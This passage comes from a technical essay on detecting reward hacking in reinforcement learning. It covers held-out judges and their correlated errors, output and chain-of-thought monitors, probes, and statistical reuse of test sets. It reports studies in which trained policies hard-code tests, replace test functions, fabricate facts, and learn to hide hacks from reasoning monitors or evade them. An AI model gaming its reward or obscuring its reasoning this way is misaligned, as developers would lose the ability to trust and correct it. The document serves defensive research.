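A second judge can still expose reward hacking, as gpt-oss-120b did for every non-reasoning judge that Liu and colleagues tried. Judges also differ in which bad answers they accept. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, no policy exploited xVerify in any of its six training runs. But xVerify compares answers with a reference, so its success may not carry over to open-ended tasks.

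A more accurate judge usually helps, even though strong models tend to make similar mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $r$, both accept a share

$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

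| Each judge's error rate | Error correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% |

In this example, reducing the error rate from 20% to 15% helps more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The last row shows that better judges can share fewer errors even if their remaining errors are more alike. The earlier formula for the share of a false gain that a check exposes gives a similar result, because halving the size of the check's errors offsets up to a doubling of their correlation with the reward's errors.

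The evidence for choosing a judge from another model family is weaker. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from five families, using simple classifiers to infer each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%, and with another type of classifier it was slightly higher. That share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing a specific pair is much more useful than checking whether the models come from different families.

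Kohli's results are similar. On the sentence questions, the correlation between judges from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between judges from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93. Part of that drop came from having seven judges instead of nine, but the correlation also rose, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult questions.

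*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a much larger comparison, of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed a question on its benchmark chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

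The held-out judge should also differ from the policy. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark answers from a range of models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

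Giving the judge different criteria has better support, at least when the training criteria are at fault. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference when it judged without the rubrics. But new criteria offer little protection against outputs that manipulate the judge. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy still got a high score on Arena-Hard, even though its instructions were quite different from those used in training.

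Some evidence suggests that changing what the judge sees can help. Undeserved reward fell when Tiwari and colleagues rephrased a policy's answers. Giving a held-out judge a plain summary of what the answer provides might also keep out some manipulative text, but the model that writes the summary could repeat the manipulation, so this would need testing.

Checking judges for logical consistency can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two judges a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both judges accept both claims, they must have made the same mistake. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and this check could prove errors in 2% to 11%. It misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct agreement.

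Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion have the best support. Reference answers revealed the fall in maths accuracy while four models' average score was still rising. Reference answers matter more as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Afrin and Shihab recommend combining a held-out judge with a different kind of check, such as an exact verifier, because two similar language models are likely to make the same mistakes.

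For open-ended tasks without an exact verifier, having people read a few outputs can be very effective. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy used its strategy consistently in more than 100 outputs, so reading even a handful from a late checkpoint would have exposed the strategy, which two language-model judges had missed.

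## How training against one monitor weakens others

When a check finds hacking, it is tempting to add its score to the reward as a penalty. Suppose the check is a monitor that gives each output a suspicion score $s$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda$ for the size of the penalty, the new reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda s$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, a hard-coded program that passes its tests and gets a suspicion score of 0.95 now earns 0.05 instead of 1.

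The policy can raise this reward by hacking less, or by hacking in ways that the monitor scores as less suspicious. The average suspicion score falls in both cases, so the developer can no longer use it to tell whether the hacking has stopped. The developer then has to rely on other checks, but training against one measurement can also change the results of another, even if the second never enters the reward. Researchers call this feedback spillover.

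### From outputs to written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor that reads this reasoning can catch hacks that are hard to see in the output. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a policy trained against such a monitor may still misbehave, while its reasoning changes so that the monitor no longer detects the misbehaviour. They proposed penalizing only outputs and leaving the reasoning out of training, so that it would remain a held-out check.

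Training against a monitor of a model's output can also weaken a monitor of its chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning. *Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, describes experiments in simple environments in which researchers penalized a policy for mentioning in its output that it had completed a task by a certain form of cheating. The policy's reasoning stopped mentioning the cheating too, although the penalty applied only to the output.

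Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, give two explanations for why training a policy to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe. First, the policy may generalise from writing safe-looking outputs to writing safe-looking reasoning. Second, because the output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

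Suppose a monitor that sees only outputs flags 60% of hacks when the model's reasoning mentions the hack and 30% when it doesn't. If each flag reduces the reward by 1, hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention get 0.3 more reward on average. The reward therefore favours reasoning that leaves out the hack, even though the monitor never reads the reasoning.

Drori and colleagues tested a remedy for each mechanism. They report in their own summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, that the remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings, with comparable or better task performance. Despite this improvement, a developer can't assume that penalizing only outputs leaves the reasoning untouched.

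Google found a larger effect in a run where the penalty reached the reasoning by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61% during training, while solution features associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

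If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10% drop even though the total rose.

The penalty probably caused the change in the reasoning, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the grader. But the evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may differ in other runs.

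Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic trained against the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. This was at least the second time Anthropic had accidentally exposed a model's reasoning to the training signal. A developer who relies on reasoning as a held-out check should therefore confirm from the training code and logs that no grader received it.

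### Spillover between monitors and probes

In July 2026, Aether Research tested whether spillover also happens between checks that work in very different ways. It trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems where the task reward depended on a single public test, so the policy could earn it by hard-coding the answer. Policies that stayed honest passed at most about 60% of the time, so hard-coding earned more reward unless a penalty offset the difference.

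The researchers used six monitors. Four were language models given instructions to rate how suspicious an answer was:

- Claude Haiku 3, the weaker model, had an AUROC of 0.90 on example hacks before training
- DeepSeek-chat, the stronger one, had an AUROC of 0.99

Each came in two versions, one that read only the output and one that also read the reasoning. The other two monitors were probes, which are small classifiers that work from a model's internal activations. One probe was trained on human-written hacks and honest solutions to the same coding problems, and the other looked for deception more generally. In each run, one monitor supplied the penalty, and the researchers only logged the scores of the other five. Control runs had no penalty.

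The researchers distinguish two ways a monitor can get worse. A monitor is evaded if hacks get lower suspicion scores than before. It is degraded if hacks and honest work become harder to tell apart, which lowers $d'$, the separation between the two groups' scores.

| | Average score of hacks | Average score of honest work |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Evaded but not degraded | 0.5 | 0.1 |
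| Degraded but not evaded | 0.9 | 0.8 |

These scores are made up, and the spread within each group stays the same. In the second row, the alarm threshold of 0.7 set before training would miss most hacks, but a new threshold of 0.3 would work as well as the old one did. In the third row, the old threshold still catches hacks but also flags most honest work, and no new threshold can restore the original separation.

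Training against a probe degraded all of the language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps even more than it degraded the other probe. Training against a weak language-model monitor also degraded the probes. Most monitors degraded slightly in the control runs too, probably because the policy's answers changed as it learned to hack, so the researchers subtracted this degradation before comparing the results.

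The strong language-model monitors held up best. The policy rarely evaded them, and training against one made most of the other monitors better at separating hacks from honest work. The size of the penalty helps explain why hacking seldom brought more reward than honest work in these runs. Suppose a strong monitor scores hacks at 0.95 and honest work at 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, a hack gets a reward of 0.05, while honest attempts get up to 0.55 on average. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the rewards are about 0.53 and 0.58, so a small drop in the monitor's score for a hack is enough to make hacking more rewarding. The researchers saw the policy explore hacks against a strong monitor only when the penalty was very low.

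However, when a strong monitor found hacks slightly less suspicious, the weak monitors' suspicion tended to fall by at least as much. This suggests that a policy that fully evaded a strong monitor might also evade the others. The evidence is thin because the researchers had to extrapolate from small changes. The few hacks that counted as evading a strong monitor often scored 0.9 instead of 1.0.

Evasion also transferred between monitors more than degradation did. If this holds more widely, resetting a held-out monitor's threshold will often be enough to keep it useful.

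The run with the boasting policy shows both kinds of failure. Its penalty came from the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output. The strong monitor with the same access was never part of the reward, but its AUROC still fell from 0.996 to 0.81. It continued to give hacks high scores, so the policy had degraded it without evading it. The weak monitors and the probes lost all ability to separate hacks from honest work, the weak monitors because they no longer rated hacks as suspicious and the probes because they rated nearly everything as suspicious.

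### What a frozen probe measures

A probe's score can change because the policy writes different text or because the policy represents the same text differently inside. Write $p_0(x)$ for the probe's score when the initial model reads text $x$, and $p_T(x)$ for its score when the trained model reads it. If $x_0$ is a hack from before training and $x_T$ one from after it, the total change is

$$p_T(x_T) - p_0(x_0) = \underbrace{p_0(x_T) - p_0(x_0)}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{p_T(x_T) - p_0(x_T)}_{\text{different representation}}$$

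The Aether researchers always ran the policy's text through a frozen copy of the initial model. The second term is therefore zero, and any loss of accuracy must come from changes in what the policy wrote. This makes it less surprising that language-model monitors and probes degraded together, since both depended on the same text. It also means the experiment did not test for failures caused by changes in the policy's internal activations on a given text. A developer who runs probes on the current policy, which takes less compute because the activations are already available, can lose accuracy through both terms.

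The Aether results come from one starting model, one coding environment and a few dozen runs, and many of the error bars are wide. The averages for evasion and degradation include only runs in which more than 10% of answers were hacks at some point, so they don't show how often spillover would occur in a typical run. The finding that held-out monitors can degrade is much better supported than any ranking of particular pairs of monitors. Before the experiments, the researchers could not have predicted even whether training against a probe would help or harm the language-model monitors.

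### Why accuracy before training predicts little

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) examined which monitors can keep working when they are part of the reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B without written reasoning on programming problems where the model could replace the function that tests its code, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. One monitor was a probe trained on other data, and the other was a judge, Qwen3 235B. Each had a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers.

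Neither gave much protection. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the policies solved far fewer problems than policies trained without the loophole.

The researchers simulated monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random, to separate the effect of how many errors a monitor makes from the effect of what kind it makes. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving performance. More accurate simulated monitors also did better than less accurate ones, so accuracy matters when errors are random. But it is a poor guide to how well a real monitor will work.

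The rewards in this environment explain why. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and the monitor subtracts 3 from any answer it flags. A hack always passes, so its average reward is $3.5 - 3a$ if the monitor has accuracy $a$ and makes random errors. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when hacking begins to spread, so its average reward is $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 3(1-a)$.

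| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

The study gives the figures for 90% accuracy, and the other rows follow from the same calculation. Honesty earns more reward than hacking when accuracy is above 82.5%. At 70%, hacking earns more, so the 70% monitor compares well mostly because the real monitors did badly. A developer could still make honesty earn more at 70% accuracy by raising the penalty from 3 to about 4.9, but this would make the reward noisier. Raising the penalty fails only at 50% accuracy, where the monitor provides no information.

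A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem if the policy can learn where the errors are. Suppose a monitor never flags honest work and flags every hack except one recognisable kind. At the start, that kind makes up 2% of hacks, so the monitor catches 98% and the average hack earns only 0.56. But the missed kind earns the full 3.5, so training makes it more common. Once all hacks are of that kind, the monitor catches none. Random errors, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, give the policy no such pattern to learn.

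Wong and colleagues found similar gaps between early and late accuracy elsewhere. In one task, the policy wrote biographies and could get a higher reward by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. On the programming task, four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable judges' accuracy fell less later. Policies trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

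The most direct evidence about held-out judges comes from three training runs whose reward included scores from the judge Qwen3 235B. The researchers had the other three judges score the same runs.

| Judge | Part of the reward? | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Yes | 43% | |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 33% | 14% to 51% |
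| GLM 5.1 | No | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The three held-out judges lost most of the accuracy that the training judge lost, even though different companies developed them. Some of the fall may reflect a larger share of hacks among the answers rather than spillover. A judge that is right about 95% of honest answers and 70% of hacks is 82.5% accurate on an even mix but only 70% accurate when every answer is a hack. The researchers also warn that stronger judges or better instructions might have done better. Still, falls this large are a good reason not to treat a second judge as safe just because its score never entered the reward.

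### How hard to push

A penalty has to be large enough to stop the hacking, but a larger penalty also increases the policy's incentive to lower the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured this pressure on the policy by dividing the average size of the penalty in the first 20 steps by the rest of the reward. Runs with more pressure were less likely to end in hacking (a correlation of −0.65). When the monitor was a probe, runs with more pressure also showed more representation drift (the second term in the equation above), although that correlation was weaker (−0.24). In the strongest setting, with a graded penalty at twice the normal weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

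These probes read the policy's own activations, so training could change both the policy's text and its representations. The text changed first, in ways that exploited errors the probe already had. The representations changed only after hacking had become common. A developer who tests a probe only at the final checkpoint would see both changes at once and could easily attribute the probe's errors to the wrong one.

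A probe's scores can also drift while it suppresses hacking, so the hacking rate alone doesn't show whether the probe still works. The researchers trained a more specific probe on hacks from three earlier unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe in the reward, none ended in hacking and the average drift was zero. With new random seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking well, but its scores drifted by −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as the original probe's.

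Discarding the answers that the monitor flags, instead of penalizing them, prevented drift in probes altogether. But policies still exploited errors that the probes already had, and discarding did not help with judges. A monitor used to discard answers is also no longer held out.

### Whether to train against monitors at all

The Aether researchers agree with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that developers must keep at least one test that they never train on, and never train on anything similar to it either. The best argument for this is that nobody can yet predict which checks a given penalty will weaken. A signal that was accurate before training may be inaccurate afterwards, and without a held-out test the developer may have no way of finding out. Google's rule against penalizing written reasoning applies this position to one signal.

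The opposing position is that a strong monitor is too useful to leave out of training, provided the developer uses it sparingly and holds others back. Leaving hacking unpenalized is also risky, since every unmonitored run on Wong and colleagues' standard set of problems ended in hacking. The researcher Joshua Clymer adds that a detection tool might take many hundreds of training steps to become totally inaccurate, so training against it briefly might do little harm. The Aether results partly support this position, because penalties from strong monitors did not generally weaken the others.

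Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report the most encouraging result for training against a monitor in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. Their monitor reads the internal activations of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They prepared it before reinforcement learning, using examples of hacking and honest work that a different model wrote, then kept it fixed. During training, flagged tokens lowered the reward, and heavily flagged answers lost credit for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps in all three runs, and the policies solved more new problems honestly than policies trained without the monitor.

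After training with the penalty in the reward, the monitor still detected nearly all known hacks from an earlier model when the researchers fed them through the trained policies. When they instead added the monitor's score directly to the training loss, the same hacks no longer triggered its original alarms by step 720. That method calculates how each weight should change to lower the score, whereas a penalty in the reward only makes some answers less likely than others.

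Wong and colleagues found drift with ordinary reward penalties, so whether a penalty is in the reward or the loss can't fully explain why the studies' results differ. The studies also used different models and monitors, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the monitor on old hacks, which shows that it could still read the policy's activations but doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind of hack. They also tested only the monitor that was in the reward, so we don't know what happened to any others.

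Training against a monitor sparingly is also hard in practice. In Wong and colleagues' runs, light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, so a developer who applies too little pressure may weaken the monitor's independence and still end up with a policy that hacks. They advise choosing capable judges whose errors are hard to learn, setting thresholds low enough to catch most hacks, and, when the monitor is a probe, discarding flagged answers instead of penalizing them. On a medical task where the policy could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, an improved judge setup that also used easier problems cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, without reducing performance. But no intervention in the study fully prevented hacking in every environment without some loss of performance.

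The case for keeping at least one check out of training is stronger, and many supporters of training against monitors accept it. Choosing which check to hold back is harder. Even the pairs that seem most different, such as a probe and a language model reading the output, affected each other in the Aether runs. A developer can measure this effect for a specific pair by planting a loophole, penalizing one monitor's score during training, logging the other's, and comparing the run with one that has no penalty. The planted loophole supplies true labels, so the developer can see a fall in the second monitor's accuracy even if both monitors fail.

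Reducing the policy's incentive to hack also helps, because less penalty is then needed. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard set, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Honest attempts earned reward more often, so the policy had less to gain from the loophole. Using easier problems puts no pressure on any monitor, and neither does repairing the loophole.

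Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used their monitor without training against it. When the monitor's score was high during generation, they adjusted the policy's activations to lower the score, leaving the weights unchanged. Detected hacking on 64 problems fell from 37.5% to zero. The policy still solved all 12 problems it had previously solved honestly, and honestly solved two more, but more of its responses ended without an answer. Because the weights don't change, the policy cannot learn to evade the monitor this way. But the adjustment changes the same activations that the monitor reads, so the developer still needs a separate check to confirm that a low score means an honest answer.

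## How developers' own choices leak the check into training

A check can stay out of the reward and still shape the policy, because the people running the training act on its results. They stop a run when its score on the check levels off, keep the checkpoint with the highest score and abandon settings that scored badly. Their choices are effectively part of the optimisation, and they favour policies that do well on the check, whether or not those policies are better.

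The risk depends largely on how much information a choice carries from the check to the policy. A choice among $N$ options carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The table ranks the usual paths, using made-up numbers to give a sense of scale.

| What the check decides | Example | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release the model | One pass or fail | 1 bit |
| When to stop, or which checkpoint to keep | One of 30 | 4.9 bits |
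| Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) | One of four settings, 20 times | 40 bits |
| The next version of the reward | Developers read verdicts on 20 criteria for 100 answers | 2,000 bits |
| Which answers to train on | Pass or fail on 100,000 answers | 100,000 bits |

A penalty in the reward passes on even more information. This ranking can change with the numbers involved, and a few bits can have a large effect on training. If a developer learns that the held-out judge scores disclaimers highly and adds a criterion rewarding them, very little information has passed, but every later training step will push the policy towards disclaimers.

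In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a limit on how much earlier analyses of a dataset can raise the chance of a misleading result. If a result has probability $\beta$ of being misleading on fresh data, and earlier analyses have revealed $k$ bits about the data, the probability is at most $2^k\beta$. A score with normal errors, for example, has a 0.13% chance of being more than three standard errors too high. Choosing among 30 checkpoints multiplies that chance by at most 30, to about 4% for the winner. After 40 bits of tuning, the limit is far above 100% and no longer guarantees anything, although the score may still be accurate.

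### The best of 30 checkpoints

Suppose that 30 checkpoints are equally good and that each held-out score has a standard error of 1.5 points. About 280 prompts would give this precision if scores vary by 25 points from prompt to prompt. The expected maximum of 30 independent standard normal draws is about 2.04, so if the errors are independent, choosing the highest score inflates it by

$$2.04 \times 1.5 \approx 3.1 \text{ points}$$

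The developer would report a 3-point gain that does not exist.

In practice, the checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and partly cancel when the checkpoints are compared. If any two checkpoints' errors have correlation $\rho$, choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint inflates its score by $3.1\sqrt{1-\rho}$ points, or about 1.5 points when $\rho$ is 0.75.

Choosing a checkpoint by the check is still worthwhile if the checkpoints really differ. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent, the winner scores about 4.3 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead reflects better quality. The peak of a held-out curve is partly luck in the same way. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the peak was the highest of about 30 readings, which probably makes the later fall look larger than it was.

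In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models. Some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck alone, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

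Each of those scores was uncertain by about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would gain roughly 20 points from luck. Meta's versions were presumably not identical, so the actual inflation of its score is unknown. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on whose models they are.

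Choosing training data to suit the leaderboard also had a large effect. With the same training budget, raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, which draws on Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues report limited benefits on other tasks. These results are consistent with training data carrying far more information about the leaderboard than the choice of a checkpoint does, though some of the gain may be real skill at answering the kinds of questions Arena users ask.

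### What fresh prompts cannot correct

Rescoring the winner on new prompts removes the sampling luck, which does not carry over from one set of prompts to another, but not the judge's systematic errors. If the held-out judge overrates confident answers, the developer will tend to choose a checkpoint that writes confidently, and the judge will overrate that checkpoint on new prompts too.

Suppose the 30 checkpoints differ in true quality, in how much the judge overrates them, and in luck, and these three factors are independent and normally distributed. The winner's expected lead over the average checkpoint then splits among the factors in proportion to their variances.

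| Source of differences | Standard deviation | Winner's lead | Lead on fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Judge's systematic error | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sampling luck | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Total | 2.7 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

Using more prompts would reduce only the sampling luck. The example is a mild case because it assumes that how much the judge overrates a checkpoint is unrelated to the checkpoint's quality. Late in a run that has gone wrong, the checkpoints the judge overrates most may be the worst ones.

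### Reusing a test set safely

Statisticians have studied the sampling part of the problem in detail. In one of Dwork and colleagues' experiments, an analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes. The labels are also random, so no classifier can be expected to beat 50% accuracy on new data. The analyst keeps attributes that correlate with the label in the same direction on both sets, then combines 500 of them into a classifier. It scores more than 63% on the held-out set, because each attribute happens to match the held-out labels slightly and combining hundreds of them adds up these chance matches. A developer who tries many small changes and keeps every one that raises the held-out score is doing something similar.

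Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For a developer with a working set of prompts and a reserved set, scored by the same judge, it would run as follows:

1. The developer submits a checkpoint, and the program computes its average score on both sets.
2. If the averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program returns the working-set average. The developer learns only that the two sets roughly agree. Random noise in the threshold hides how close the call was.
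3. If they differ by more, the program returns the reserved-set average with some noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Each disagreement therefore uses up some of the reserved set, while agreement uses up almost none. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. The formal guarantee is much less practical, because the paper's formula would require about 4.8 million reserved prompts to answer 30 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in their proof are not meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment.

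In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) solve the narrower problem of keeping the best score on a competition leaderboard accurate. Their algorithm stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats it by a set margin, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. A practical version sets the margin at one standard error of the paired difference between the new submission and the previous best.

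This works because lucky records are rare. Among 1,000 equally good submissions, only seven or eight on average would set a new record by chance, even with no required margin. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of $\log(k)/n$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples. If a leaderboard publishes every score, its error can grow with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so four times as many submissions can double it.

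Blum and Hardt demonstrated this with an attack that submits random answers and takes a majority vote of the ones that scored well. The ordinary leaderboard showed a strong but false improvement, while the Ladder's error stayed small. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a competition website, through the Ladder and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm but not that it was needed.

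The number of people with access also matters. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts and with the inverse cube of the error allowed. Ten researchers who each get their own feedback would need about ten times as many prompts as one, so a limit on queries should cover the whole organisation.

The Ladder never reports a fall in the score, which is a drawback for detecting reward hacking. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, it would have shown the held-out score levelling off but not the later decline.

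### Why ImageNet's rankings survived

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether heavy reuse makes a test set worthless, as the results above would suggest. They studied two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had tuned their models on for almost ten years. They built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran old and new models on them.

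Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the rankings hardly changed. With $L_S$ for a model's error rate on the old test set, $L_{S'}$ for its error rate on the new one, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ for its error rates on the full populations of images behind each set, the difference splits into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

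The first part is overfitting from reuse, the second comes from differences in how people collected the images, and the third is chance. Chance is too small to explain the drops, since the new ImageNet set has 10,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 1 point.

Newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new test than older ones. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have lost more, because they came after more years of tuning. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost the original scores by including only the easiest of their new images, so they attribute the drop to a small difference in difficulty. These results are strong evidence that ordinary reuse of the old test did little damage.

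One reason may be that the models were so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more times before overfitting to it, in both theory and experiment. Like correlation between checkpoints, it leaves less room for one model to score well by luck. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason, which is that researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder.

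### How much of this applies to a judge

As with ImageNet, sampling luck should not inflate a held-out score much when developers look at it a few dozen times, because checkpoints of one policy are probably at least as similar to one another as classifiers from different laboratories are.

Recht and colleagues' result carries over poorly to errors that a model can exploit. An image's label is fixed before the classifier sees the image, so the classifier's output can't change it, but a judge decides what counts as right after reading the answer, so the answer can influence the verdict. If a developer repeated the study with new prompts and the same judge, the rankings might survive because the judge made the same mistakes again. A fair equivalent would need new prompts and a different source of verdicts. The theorems have the same limit, because they guarantee only that a reported score is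 close to this judge's average score over all such prompts, which may be far from true quality.

Selection is still a much weaker pressure than training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the argument with a simple example. Suppose that 10% of training methods produce a good model, and that a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer trains against the test, bad models may simply learn to pass it, and the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. If the developer instead discards every model that fails and tries another method at random, the chance is

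$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

The calculation is right if retries are random, but real developers learn from each failure, as the post acknowledges. If their adjustments raise the pass rate of bad models from 10% to 50%, the chance that a passing model is good drops to 17%. Retries can also fail together, since methods that share a flaw will often all produce bad models. A weak test achieves little even if retries are random. If 1% of models are good and they are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, about 2% of passing models are good.

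A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the clean division between training and validation signals. It points out that an ordinary training objective already contains many rough proxies for what developers want, so developers must choose which ones to hold back. This is a reasonable correction, but the main point stands because discarding a few models leaks only a few bits of information about the test, while training on the test can exploit its weaknesses over thousands of gradient steps.

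### Checking often without revealing much

A developer who checks only at the end will find hacking late. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the held-out score peaked 360 steps before the end of the 600-step run. But a developer who looks at the score every 20 steps has 30 chances to adjust the training in response, and after enough adjustments a good score will mostly reflect the developer's tuning to the check.

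A check can run often and still reveal little. Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm, SparseValidate, returns only a pass or an alarm for each question and stops after a set number of alarms. While the run keeps passing, the developer learns very little that could guide tuning.

We can calculate the saving from standard bounds. Suppose a developer wants all 30 held-out averages to be within 5 points of the judge's true average, with 95% confidence, however they respond to earlier results. The number of prompts needed depends on how many different histories of results they could have seen.

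| What the developer sees at each check | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the end | 1,400 |
| Pass or alarm, with at most three alarms | 2,400 |
| The score, to a tenth of a point | 41,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and a developer who isn't trying to game the check needs far fewer prompts. But the comparison suggests that frequent alarms require many fewer prompts than frequent exact scores. An alarm doesn't show what went wrong, so the developer still has to read outputs, preferably from the working prompts.

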